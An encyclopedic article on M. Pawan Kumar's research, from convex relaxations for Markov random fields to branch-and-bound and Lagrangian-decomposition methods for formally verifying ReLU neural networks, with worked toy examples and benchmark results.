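# M. Pawan Kumar on scalable formal verification of neural networks

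## Who M. Pawan Kumar is and what verifying a neural network means

M. Pawan Kumar is a computer scientist who designs optimisation algorithms for computer vision and machine learning. His contribution to AI safety is in the formal verification of neural networks, which means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it does not. While at the University of Oxford, he and his students reformulated this as an optimisation problem and looked for faster ways to solve it, first with a search method called branch and bound and later with bounds from Lagrangian decomposition.

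Kumar received a PhD in computing from Oxford Brookes University in 2008, and his thesis won the British Machine Vision Association's Sullivan prize. The Torr Vision Group, led by the computer-vision researcher Philip Torr, lists him among its graduates. According to an older profile on the online-course platform Coursera, he then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Oxford in 2008 and at Stanford University from 2009 to 2011. The speaker's biography for STAI CDT's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), a summer-school lecture for doctoral students in safe and trusted AI, lists his later positions at École Centrale Paris from 2012 to 2015, in Oxford's engineering faculty from 2015 to 2021, and then at DeepMind as a research scientist. At Oxford he led the OVAL (Optimization for Vision and Learning) group, whose interests ranged from training deep networks to global optimisation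 for verification.

Some Oxford pages are out of date. ELLIS Oxford, a machine-learning network at the university, still lists Kumar as an associate professor, while the engineering department's staff list at the University of Oxford no longer has his name. The author list of *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, dated May 2025, places him at Google DeepMind. So the DeepMind post is well documented up to mid-2025 and probable, though not confirmed, for late 2026. (The Pawan Kumar of IIIT Hyderabad, who also publishes on machine learning, is someone else.)

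### Hard discrete problems and easier substitutes

Much of Kumar's earlier research follows one method. It starts with a problem that has a finite but enormous number of candidate answers, drops some of the constraints that make it hard, and solves the easier problem that remains. The result is then used as an approximation to the original or as a bound on it. Verification uses the same method, but it is easier to see in the earlier work because the arithmetic is simpler.

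That setting is the Markov random field, a probability model over many variables, each of which takes one of a few labels and has links to its neighbours. In image segmentation the variables might be pixels and the labels "cow" and "grass". A labelling $f$ has an energy

$$Q(f)=\sum_{a}\theta_{a;f(a)}+\sum_{(a,b)}\theta_{ab;f(a)f(b)}.$$

The first sum adds a penalty for each variable's own label, for instance when a green pixel is labelled "cow". The second adds a penalty for each pair of neighbours based on their combination of labels, usually a larger one when the labels differ. The probability of a labelling is proportional to $e^{-Q(f)}$, so the most probable labelling has the lowest energy. Finding it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference. With $n$ variables and $h$ labels there are $h^n$ labellings, and no known method finds the best one in reasonable time for every such model.

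To relax the problem, let $y_{a;i}$ be 1 if variable $a$ takes label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_{ab;ij}$ stand for the product $y_{a;i}\,y_{b;j}$. The energy is then a plain weighted sum of the $y$'s and $Y$'s. All the difficulty sits in two requirements: that each $y$ is a whole number, and that each $Y$ really is a product. The linear programming relaxation lets $y$ take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps only some consequences of the product rule:

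$$\sum_i y_{a;i}=1,\qquad \sum_j Y_{ab;ij}=y_{a;i},\qquad Y_{ab;ij}\ge 0.$$

Every labelling still satisfies these constraints, but so do many fractional points that correspond to no labelling. The minimum over this larger set is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum.

The linear program's bound can be correct but too loose to be of much use. Suppose three variables all neighbour one another, there are two labels, and each pair that shares a label adds 1 to the energy. Two of the three variables must share a label, so the lowest true energy is 1. But the linear program can set every $y$ to one half and put all the weight of each pair on the two combinations where the labels differ, which gives a bound of 0.

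*An Analysis of Convex Relaxations for MAP Estimation of Discrete MRFs* (Kumar, Kolmogorov and Torr, 2009) compares the tightness of three relaxations: the linear program above, a quadratic program and a second-order cone program. The last two allow curved objectives or constraints, and the cone program replaces the product rule with inequalities between squares. The paper proves that the quadratic and cone relaxations are equivalent and that the linear program strictly dominates both, despite its simpler form. It extends this result to a large class of cone programs, then uses it to design new ones that improve on the earlier relaxations by adding constraints over whole cycles or cliques of variables. A preliminary version received an honorable mention for the outstanding student paper award at the 2007 NIPS conference.

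The linear programming relaxation had to be fast to solve as well as tight. It is exact for "submodular" energies, and when every disagreement between two neighbours carries the same penalty, rounding its fractional answer gives a labelling with an expected energy of at most twice the optimum. But the general-purpose solvers of the time could handle only a few thousand variables and constraints, which is tiny for an image. Researchers therefore turned to specialised algorithms for the dual problem, a maximisation problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. Researchers working on verification later faced the same trade-off between a tight bound and a fast one.

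Kumar also worked on move-making algorithms, which improve a labelling by repeatedly choosing the best of a large family of changes, and designed moves with the same worst-case guarantees as the linear program. OBJCUT, developed with Torr and Andrew Zisserman, added a model of an object's shape to the energy so that the minimum would pick out a whole cow and not just a patch of brown. Self-paced learning, developed with Ben Packer and Daphne Koller, trains a model first on the examples it currently fits easily and adds harder ones as training goes on. With other colleagues, he found ways to solve relaxations of dense conditional random fields, in which every pixel is linked to every other, without visiting each pair individually.

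Kumar has also worked on training. Average precision (a score for ranked lists) and top-k error (which forgives a classifier if the right label is among its k best guesses) both change in jumps, so ordinary gradient methods cannot optimise them directly. Kumar and colleagues developed efficient ways to train on average precision and a smooth substitute for top-k error. With Leonard Berrada and Zisserman, he developed Deep Frank–Wolfe (DFW) and ALI-G, optimisers for deep networks that compute a step size at each update, so the user does not have to tune a schedule by hand. A study of networks that learn several tasks at once found that simply adding up the tasks' losses, known as "unitary scalarization", did about as well as more elaborate methods when combined with standard regularisation. Two other projects optimised computer programs. Adaptive neural compilation turned a program into a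 differentiable form so that gradient descent could make it faster on the inputs it receives in practice, and learned superoptimization trained the proposals used in a random search for faster equivalent code.

Kumar also co-authored the papers on two well-known DeepMind systems that search over programs. FunSearch, presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), pairs a language model that writes candidate programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them. AlphaEvolve extends the idea to a coding agent that edits whole algorithms. Novikov and colleagues report that it found, among other results, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications. Neither system verifies neural networks, though Romera-Paredes and colleagues remark, as a point in favour of programs, that checking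 design specifications is notoriously hard for neural networks.

### The case for proofs

Kumar's published reasons for tackling that difficulty are practical. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, was published by the NeurIPS conference in 2018 with Kumar as last author. Its introduction says that safety-critical industries have made little use of neural networks because the networks have a reputation as black boxes with unpredictable behaviour. Developers mostly check a trained network by scoring it on data held back from training. The introduction counters this practice with Edsger Dijkstra's line that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and uses the self-driving car as its example.

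In his talks from the Oxford years, he makes the same case and adds personalised medicine. The abstract of a March 2019 seminar, on the site of the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2019), describes formal verification as a key step in deployment because the risk of an error in such applications is very high. It also lists the mathematical obstacles that limit the size of solvable problems as a topic of the talk, so he was not presenting the method as ready for use. The list of motivations had grown by the July 2023 lecture, for which STAI CDT's abstract names the certification of robustness and also "applications in science". None of these texts offers a view on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.

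### What a verifier has to prove

The networks are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. Every layer except the last then passes each resulting number through the ReLU function, $\max(x,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, layer $i$ computes $\hat{x}_i=W_i x_{i-1}+b_i$ and then, if it isn't the last layer, $x_i=\max(\hat{x}_i,0)$. The whole network computes the function $f$.

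A specification consists of a bounded set $C$ of allowed inputs and a property $P$ of the output. To verify the network is to prove

$$x\in C \;\Longrightarrow\; P(f(x)),$$

that is, that $f(x)$ has the property for every single $x$ in $C$. The commonest specification is adversarial robustness around one image. Let $a$ be an image whose correct label is $y_a$, and let $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius, be the largest change that the specification allows to any pixel. Then

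$$C=\{x:\ \|x-a\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\},\qquad P:\ f(x)_{y_a}\ge f(x)_{y}\ \text{ for every label } y.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change, so $C$ is a box around the image. The property holds if the correct label scores at least as high as every other label throughout the box.

Bunel and colleagues turn any such question into one about the sign of a minimum. For a property that is a single inequality, $c^\top f(x)\ge b$, they add a final layer with weights $c$ and constant $-b$, so that the network outputs the single number $g(x)=c^\top f(x)-b$. If the minimum of $g$ over $C$ is positive, the property holds everywhere, and the minimum is the margin by which it holds. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. When a property joins several inequalities with "and", $g(x)$ is the smallest of the corresponding numbers, and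 with "or" it is the largest. Extra layers can compute both. For robustness, $g(x)$ is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

Their toy example has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

$$y=-\max(x_1+x_2,\,0)-\max(-x_1-x_2,\,0).$$

The property to prove is $y>-5$. However many inputs someone samples, they will only see outputs between −4 and 0, which satisfy the property. This is encouraging but not a proof, since as far as they know, an input they haven't tested could violate it. On a real network with thousands of inputs, finding no counterexample is far from proving that none exists. Searching for one with gradient descent gives stronger evidence but still can't rule one out.

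An incomplete verifier produces proofs only some of the time. The kind that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Here $x_1+x_2$ lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 4, and $y$ can never fall below −8. This lower bound is valid and proves $y>-9$, but it can't settle whether $y>-5$. The bound is loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as if both could reach 4 together, when one of them is always zero.

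Given enough time, a complete verifier proves or disproves every specification it accepts. For the toy network, splitting on the sign of $x_1+x_2$ is enough. Where the sum is positive or zero, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 4, so $y\ge-4$. By symmetry, the same bound holds where the sum is negative. The true minimum is −4, so the property holds with a margin of 1. If the property were $y>-3$, a complete verifier would return a counterexample such as (2, 2). *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists the main designs for complete verifiers: logic solvers extended with arithmetic (SMT solvers), mixed integer programming, and branch and bound.

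Kumar calls the two kinds "approximate" and "exact". *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of his VMCAI School tutorial, also from his Oxford years, describes a different use for the approximate methods. They may fail to prove a property, but developers can use them during training to produce networks that an exact method can usually verify efficiently.

### How hard the problem is

Splitting on signs works for any ReLU network. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, and an ordinary linear program finds its minimum. But there can be too many cases to check one by one. One benchmark network in Bunel and colleagues' experiments has four layers of 25 hidden units, which is small by modern standards, yet its 100 ReLUs allow $2^{100}$ combinations of signs, more than $10^{30}$. Many of those combinations can never occur, and a good verifier rules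 out most of the rest in bulk, but verification can still take a very long time in the worst case.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone who has a counterexample can demonstrate it quickly by running the network on it. But every other problem with quickly checkable answers can be translated into this one, so a method that was fast on all verification problems would be fast on all of those too. No short certificate is known in general for showing that a counterexample doesn't exist. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* credits the NP-completeness result to Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves it using linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

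A short construction shows where the hardness comes from. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. Give each variable an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, write $\ell$ for $x_i$ or, if the clause negates the variable, $1-x_i$, and define

$$g(x)=\sum_{\text{clauses}}\max(0,\;1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3)\;+\;\sum_i\bigl(x_i-\max(0,\;2x_i-1)\bigr).$$

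This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The second sum is zero only when every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and the first is zero only when the three terms of every clause add up to at least 1. So $g$ is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when the clauses have a satisfying assignment. A method that can verify whether $g(x)>0$ on the whole box can therefore solve 3-SAT.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks just four units wide, with convex sets of inputs and target outputs inside a four-dimensional cube, so depth alone can make it hard. These results assume exact arithmetic. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the network runs on finite-width numbers, as it does on a real computer, and the specification concerns their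 individual bits. PSPACE is a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

NP-completeness does not imply that verification must take exponential time. Claims that it must have usually relied on a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines the hypothesis as the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ time, meaning time with an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false, so lower bounds that assumed it have lost their support. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to polynomial factors.

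This changes little for someone with a network to verify. The new running time still grows far faster than any polynomial, and translating a network into 3-SAT enlarges the problem, which could easily cancel the speedup. The problem is still NP-complete, and whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm remains open. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case and is not a guide to how long a given verifier will take on the networks people actually build. Bunel and colleagues concluded that verifiers could be meaningfully compared only by experiment, and no one had yet run such a comparison.

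## Verifying a network by branch and bound

By 2017, researchers in different fields had built several complete verifiers that looked like unrelated algorithms. Bunel and colleagues showed that many of them are versions of one algorithm, branch and bound, and differ only in a few replaceable parts. Researchers could then investigate which parts limited a verifier's performance and replace them with better ones. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to convolutional networks, the kind that process images.

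### The loop

The verifier needs the sign of the minimum of $g$, the single number that the modified network outputs. Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems, which at first holds only the original problem over the whole input set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list. The group's own code takes the one with the lowest lower bound.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it, either by cutting the range of one input or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input.
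3. For each part, run the network on some input in it. The result is an upper bound on the minimum, since the minimum can't be higher than any value the network actually produces. If it is negative, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
4. For each part, solve a relaxation to get a lower bound. If the bound is positive, discard the part. Otherwise put it on the list.

The property is proved when the list of subproblems is empty. The verifier can stop as soon as the sign of the minimum is clear, whereas finding the exact minimum would require continuing until the upper and lower bounds met. If the loop splits ReLUs, it must eventually finish, because a subproblem in which every ReLU has a fixed sign is linear and its lower bound is exact.

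In the toy network from the previous section, the two ReLUs output $a=\max(x_1+x_2,0)$ and $b=\max(-x_1-x_2,0)$, so $y=-a-b$. To prove $y>-5$, the loop tries to show that $g=y+5$ is positive. The interval bound shows only that $g\ge-3$, and the input (0, 0) gives $g=5$, so the property is neither proved nor disproved. The loop then splits on the sign of $x_1+x_2$, which fixes both ReLUs at once. Each half has $g\ge1$, so the loop discards both, and the proof is complete after three subproblems.

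Cutting the range of $x_1$ at zero works less well. Interval arithmetic then gives only $y\ge-6$ in each half, so the loop also has to cut $x_2$ in both halves and visits seven subproblems instead of three. On a real network, a series of poor splits can increase the work by a much larger factor.

### Reluplex and Planet as special cases

Reluplex and Planet, a verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers, are both SMT solvers, and neither looks much like the loop above.

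Reluplex searches for a counterexample by giving every variable a value and repairing the constraints those values break. On the toy network, it starts with all zeros. A counterexample needs $y\le-5$, so it sets $a=1$ and $b=4$, ignoring the ReLUs at first. It then repairs $b$ by setting that unit's input to 4, which breaks the linear constraints, and repairs those by moving to $x_1=x_2=-2$. Now $a$ is 1 although its input is −4, so its ReLU still needs repair. These repairs could go on forever, so when Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU too often, it splits the problem into one case where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive.

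Planet instead sets the ReLUs to on or off, one at a time. After each assignment, it checks whether the assignments so far still allow a counterexample, and it backtracks if they don't.

Bunel and colleagues describe Reluplex and Planet by the same three choices: which subproblem comes next, how to split it, and how to bound it. Neither solver ranks its subproblems, and both split on ReLUs. Reluplex favours the ReLUs it has repaired most often, while Planet has no rule for choosing among them. Planet computes its bounds with a tighter relaxation than Reluplex does. The three choices don't fully describe either solver, because both also use conflict analysis, which infers from one failed combination of splits which others must fail.

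### The triangle relaxation

Take an ambiguous ReLU with input $\hat{x}$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, and output $x$. Reluplex replaces the rule $x=\max(\hat{x},0)$ with

$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge\hat{x},\qquad x\le u.$$

Planet keeps the first two inequalities and tilts the third:

$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge\hat{x},\qquad x\le \frac{u(\hat{x}-l)}{u-l}.$$

On a plot of $x$ against $\hat{x}$, Planet's region is a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. It is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter.

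In the toy network both ReLUs have inputs between −4 and 4. Reluplex's version allows $a=b=4$ and so gives $y\ge-8$, no better than interval arithmetic. With $s=x_1+x_2$, the triangle gives $a\le(s+4)/2$ and $b\le(-s+4)/2$. Adding these gives $a+b\le4$, so $y\ge-4$, which proves the property without any split. (The journal paper's own walkthrough prints −3 for this bound. That must be a slip, as the network outputs −4 at the input (2, 2).)

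The triangle also follows from the method Kumar had used on Markov random fields. Mixed integer programming describes a ReLU with a variable $\delta$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, together with the constraints

$$x\ge0,\qquad x\ge\hat{x},\qquad x\le u\,\delta,\qquad x\le\hat{x}-l(1-\delta).$$

Suppose $\delta$ can now take any value from 0 to 1. As $\delta$ increases, one upper limit on $x$ rises and the other falls, so $x$ can be largest where the two are equal, at $\delta=(\hat{x}-l)/(u-l)$. Substituting this value gives the slanted edge of the triangle.

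The relaxation needs values for $l$ and $u$ at every hidden unit. A verifier can compute these "intermediate bounds" quickly with interval arithmetic, or more tightly by solving two linear programs for each unit, layer by layer. Tighter intermediate bounds make the triangles smaller and the final bound tighter. After a split, many of the intermediate bounds can be tightened further, but only by recomputing them, which takes time.

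### The aircraft experiment

Bunel and colleagues tested these ideas on ACAS, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five inputs from sensor measurements, has six layers of 50 ReLUs, and scores five possible manoeuvres. The task was to prove or disprove 188 specifications, with a limit of two hours each on a single processor core.

The group's best verifier here was BaBSB, which splits on inputs. For each input, it estimates the lower bound for each half of the range with a fast formula by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, then picks the input for which the lower of the two estimates is highest. It solves the linear programs only after making this choice. The group also ran two simpler versions. BaB always cuts the widest input range in half, and reluBaB splits the first ambiguous ReLU it comes to.

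| Verifier | Splits on | How it chooses | Relaxation | Average time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs | most often repaired | flat upper limit | 0.30 s |
| Planet | ReLUs | no rule | triangle, built once | 0.0015 s |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | first ambiguous one | triangle, rebuilt after each split | 1.69 s |
| BaB | inputs | widest range | triangle, rebuilt after each split | 2.11 s |
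| BaBSB | inputs | fast bound estimates | triangle, rebuilt after each split | 1.81 s |

The times come from a subset of 20 specifications. On the full set, Reluplex solved 149 of 188 specifications (79.26%) within two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour and reached Reluplex's total in roughly a hundredth of the time.

Better bounds account for part of this. reluBaB and Planet use the same kind of split and the same triangle relaxation, but reluBaB did far better because it recomputes the intermediate bounds after every split. Better choice of splits accounts for much of the rest, as BaBSB visited about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. Splitting on inputs rather than ReLUs made little difference in itself, since BaB and reluBaB performed similarly, but it made the fast estimates easy to use.

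Some of the gap may have come from software. Reluplex and Planet ran on GLPK, a free linear-programming solver, while the group's methods used Gurobi, a commercial one that may be faster. But the solver can't explain all of it, because Planet spent about a thousandth as long on each subproblem as reluBaB did and still performed worse, since it had to visit so many more. The result also doesn't hold for every network. On a shallower one that predicts vehicle collisions, Reluplex and Planet were extremely fast and reluBaB was much slower than the rest.

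### Why images need a different split

A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. BaBSB would have to estimate two bounds for every pixel before each split, and halving one pixel's range usually changes little. The larger digit network in the journal paper has 4,804 ReLUs, so a verifier that splits only on inputs also leaves out most of the possible splits.

The computationally intensive bounds fail here too. With a 100-second limit, reluBaB, Planet, Reluplex and Neurify (a verifier that picks ReLUs by their gradients) solved none of the easier digit specifications, and BaBSB solved a few. On the larger network, a single linear program took more than two seconds, so recomputing thousands of intermediate bounds after each split was impractical.

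The group's answer was BaBSR, which splits on ReLUs, uses cheap intermediate bounds and solves a linear program only for the final lower bound. It chooses the ambiguous ReLU with the highest score

$$s=\left|\max(0,\lambda b)-\frac{u}{u-l}\lambda b+\frac{ul}{u-l}\max(\lambda,0)\right|.$$

Here $b$ is the constant added to the unit's input, and $\lambda$ is a weight that estimates how strongly the unit affects the output bound. The constant contributes 0 when the unit is off, $\lambda b$ when it is on, and the middle term while the unit is still ambiguous. The last term estimates how much the slack in the triangle loosens the bound. It is zero unless $\lambda$ is positive, which is when a larger output from the unit would lower $g$. One backward pass through the network gives $\lambda$ for every unit, so scoring thousands of ReLUs takes about as long as scoring one.

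The score is rough because it ignores the effect of a split on all the other units. BaBSR still beat a mixed integer solver and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, on the larger digit network. On a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs, it did best on easy specifications but fell slightly behind the mixed integer solver on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the score becomes unreliable after many splits. BaBSR also did badly on artificial networks with strongly correlated units, because fixing one ReLU nearly fixes several others, which the score ignores.

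### Learning to choose the split

Strong branching, a much better rule long known in integer programming, tries every possible split, computes the lower bounds of both resulting parts, and keeps the split that improves them most. With thousands of ReLUs and a linear program to solve for each part, this is far too slow to use at every step. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second network to imitate strong branching.

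Their imitator is a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input and computes a list of numbers for each node. Here the graph is the network under verification. Each unit is a node, described by its bounds, its constant and its values in the relaxation's solution, and each weight is an edge. The graph network passes information forward and then backward through the layers a few times, then scores each ambiguous ReLU. Because it applies the same learned functions at every layer, it can run on networks of other sizes.

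Lu and Kumar measured the quality of a split by how far it moves the bound toward zero. If the subproblem has lower bound $L<0$ and its two parts have lower bounds $L_1$ and $L_2$, the relative improvement is

$$m=\frac{\min(L_1,0)+\min(L_2,0)-2L}{-2L}.$$

This is 0 if the split achieves nothing and 1 if it settles both parts. They trained the graph network to rank splits with a high $m$ above those with a low one. The training examples came from searches on 565 images, where strong branching took too much computation to run on more than a selection of ReLUs at each step. When the network's chosen split improves the bound too little, they use a fast hand-designed rule for that step instead. Without this fallback, one bad choice tends to lead to another, since the new subproblems look much like the old one.

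The learned rule roughly halved both the average time and the number of subproblems compared with BaBSR on 1,666 specifications for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. On the hardest group, timeouts fell from 41% to 22%. Without retraining, the rule also cut the average time by over 40% on two larger networks, but on the wider of the two it timed out on 12.7% of specifications. BaBSR had solved all of these, because Lu and Kumar had used BaBSR to select the specifications.

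### Filtered Smart Branching and the OVAL benchmark

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues returned to hand-designed rules. Their Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) replaces $\max(0,\lambda b)$ in BaBSR's score with $\min(0,\lambda b)$, to favour splits that help both parts over splits that help only one. FSB then takes at most two candidates from each layer, one by this score and one by how much the triangle's slack is estimated to loosen the bound. It computes lower bounds for both parts of each candidate with a fast method and picks the candidate whose worse part has the highest bound. On a network with five ReLU layers, FSB tests at most ten candidates instead of thousands.

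To compare the rules, De Palma and colleagues used a subset of Lu and Kumar's data, which they named OVAL after the group. It has three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 ReLUs. All three were trained to be more robust. Each network comes with 100 specifications. For each one, the verifier must determine whether a change within a given perturbation radius can turn one image's label into one particular wrong label. Lu and Kumar had set each radius by a binary search with BaBSR, so that the problem would be neither trivial nor hopeless for BaBSR. This makes the benchmark good for distinguishing between verifiers, but it doesn't show how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images. It may also favour BaBSR's rivals, since it concentrates on cases that are difficult for BaBSR.

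All three rules ran with the same bounding method and a one-hour limit. The entries are average times, with timeouts in brackets.

| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR score | 823 s (20%) | 524 s (11%) | 234 s (4%) |
| Graph network | 634 s (14%) | 275 s (6%) | 88 s (1%) |
| FSB | 546 s (12%) | 247 s (6%) | 32 s (0%) |

FSB was the fastest on all three networks, and it needs no training. One timeout inflates its margin over the graph network on Deep. A timeout counts as a full hour, so it contributes 36 seconds of the graph network's 88-second average. Without that specification, the average would be about 53 seconds, still slower than FSB. Testing the shortlist seems to matter more than the new score, since on Deep, using the new score alone took 256 seconds, slightly longer than using the old one.

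In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call FSB the standard branching heuristic in recent work and try to improve on it in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics processors. Their rule simulates two splits ahead instead of one for the first five rounds, then switches to FSB. On specifications that needed a full search, it was 15 to 24% faster on average than FSB but solved only two more in total across six networks. Learned branching rules have been less influential. Davis and colleagues note that they need training in advance and usually depend on the kind of data they were trained on.

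### Searching for counterexamples

Good lower bounds don't help much when a specification is false, because the loop can then stop only by finding a counterexample. Planet doesn't search for one early, and it solved none of the false aircraft specifications. The group's verifiers solved most of these very quickly. They tried random inputs in each subproblem or, in BaBSR's case, ran the network on the worst input found by the linear program.

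Florian Jaeckle and Kumar later used a graph neural network to guide a step-by-step search for an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that the network under test classifies differently. As in Lu and Kumar's work on choosing splits, the graph has the structure of the network under test. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the method can complement a verifier but not replace one.

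Current tools combine the two. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN first attacked the network, then tried an incomplete verifier, and started branch and bound only if both had failed. On one CIFAR-10 network, it solved 59 specifications with FSB, 40 of them before branch and bound began.

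## Faster bounds through Lagrangian decomposition

During branch and bound, a verifier spends most of its time computing lower bounds. BaBSR, the group's verifier for image networks, used Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, to solve a linear program for every subproblem. Gurobi runs on CPUs and can't easily exploit the repeated structure of a convolutional layer. When De Palma and colleagues set a time limit to stop it early, the bounds became much worse and the running time barely fell.

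The group presented a replacement at a conference in 2020 and extended it in the 2021 paper that also introduced FSB. The method uses Lagrangian decomposition, a technique from the 1980s that splits a large problem into smaller ones and penalizes differences between their solutions. Similar decompositions were already used in MAP inference.

### Copies and prices

In a network, each hidden unit's input $\hat{x}_k$ plays two roles. It is the result of one linear layer, and it is what the next ReLU receives. The method gives each role its own copy, $\hat{x}_{A,k}$ for the linear layer's result and $\hat{x}_{B,k}$ for the ReLU's input, and adds the constraint that the two must be equal. It then drops that constraint and puts a price $\rho_k$ on any difference:

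$$q(\rho)=\min\;\hat{x}_{A,n}+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\rho_k^\top(\hat{x}_{B,k}-\hat{x}_{A,k}).$$

Here $\hat{x}_{A,n}$ is the network's scalar output, and the minimum is over all values that satisfy the remaining constraints, with the triangle relaxation replacing each ambiguous ReLU.

Any choice of $\rho$ gives a valid lower bound. When the network runs on a real input, the two copies agree, so the sum is zero and the expression equals the network's output. The minimum also covers cases where the copies disagree, so it cannot exceed the network's true minimum output. The solver can therefore stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

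Without the equality constraints, the problem falls apart into separate pieces. The first piece minimises a linear function over the input set. If that set is a box, the solver sets each input to its lowest or highest value, depending on a sign. Every later piece consists of one ReLU layer and the linear layer after it, and splits further into one small problem per unit. For an ambiguous ReLU with input between $l$ and $u$, the solver has to minimise $\rho\hat{x}-cx$ over the triangle, where $c$ depends on the next layer's weights and prices. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so three values are enough:

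$$\min\{\rho\,l,\;\;0,\;\;(\rho-c)\,u\}.$$

To improve the bound, the solver moves $\rho$ in the direction of the disagreement $\hat{x}_B-\hat{x}_A$ and solves the pieces again. De Palma and colleagues also built a "proximal" version that adds a penalty on the squared disagreement. The penalty makes each step's problem smoother and gives a formula for the best step size in each layer.

### The toy network again

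The toy network has two ReLUs, each with an input between −4 and 4, and outputs minus their sum. The task is still to prove $y>-5$. Here $c=1$ for both ReLUs, so the three-corner check gives these values for each one:

| Corner (input, output) | Formula | Value at ρ = 0 | Value at ρ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 0) | −4ρ | 0 | −2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4(ρ − 1) | −4 | −2 |
| Lowest | | −4 | −2 |

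The first linear layer contributes $-4|\rho_1-\rho_2|$, which is zero when $\rho_1=\rho_2$. The bound at $\rho=(0,0)$ is therefore −8, the same as the interval arithmetic bound.

For both ReLUs, the solution is at the corner with input 4. For the first layer, every input $x$ gives the same objective value, so the solver may pick any of them. If it picks $x=(0,0)$, the linear layer outputs (0, 0) and the copies differ by (4, 4). A step of size 1/8 in that direction gives $\rho=(½,½)$ and raises the bound to −4, which proves the property without a split.

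The result depends on how the tie is broken, though. With $x=(2,2)$, the linear layer produces (4, −4), the disagreement is (0, 8), and the same step leads to $\rho=(0,1)$ and a bound of −12, which is valid but worse than the starting one. On real networks, the solvers take many small steps and don't start from zero.

De Palma and colleagues start from CROWN, a fast method that bounds each ReLU by one line above and one below, then passes these lines backward through the network. They prove that any bound of this type corresponds to some $\rho$, which a single backward pass can compute. In the toy network, the upper line has slope ½, so CROWN gives $\rho=(½,½)$.

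### Fewer prices than the earlier dual

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues had already published a fast dual method in 2018, and Dvijotham is also a co-author of the 2021 paper. Their dual has two sets of multipliers: $\mu$ for the equations of the linear layers and $\lambda$ for those of the ReLUs. Write $d(\mu,\lambda)$ for its bound. For ReLU networks, De Palma and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{\mu,\lambda}d(\mu,\lambda)=\max_\rho q(\rho),\qquad q(\mu)\ge d(\mu,\lambda)\ \text{ for every }\mu,\lambda.$$

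Both duals have the same best possible bound, which equals the minimum of the triangle relaxation. But at any given $\mu$, the new dual's bound is at least as tight as the older dual's for every $\lambda$. In the toy network with $\mu=(½,½)$, the older dual gives −12 for $\lambda=(0,0)$, −8 for $(½,½)$ and −4 for $(1,1)$. The new dual gives −4 without requiring a search for $\lambda$.

In practice this advantage was modest. When De Palma and colleagues tried several bounding methods in BaBSR, the average time on the OVAL benchmark's Base network was 813 seconds with the older dual and 809 with the proximal solver. On the Deep network, the times were 257 and 207 seconds. Gurobi took 1,352 seconds on Base and 783 on Deep, so most of the gain came from replacing it with a fast dual solver, whichever of the two was used.

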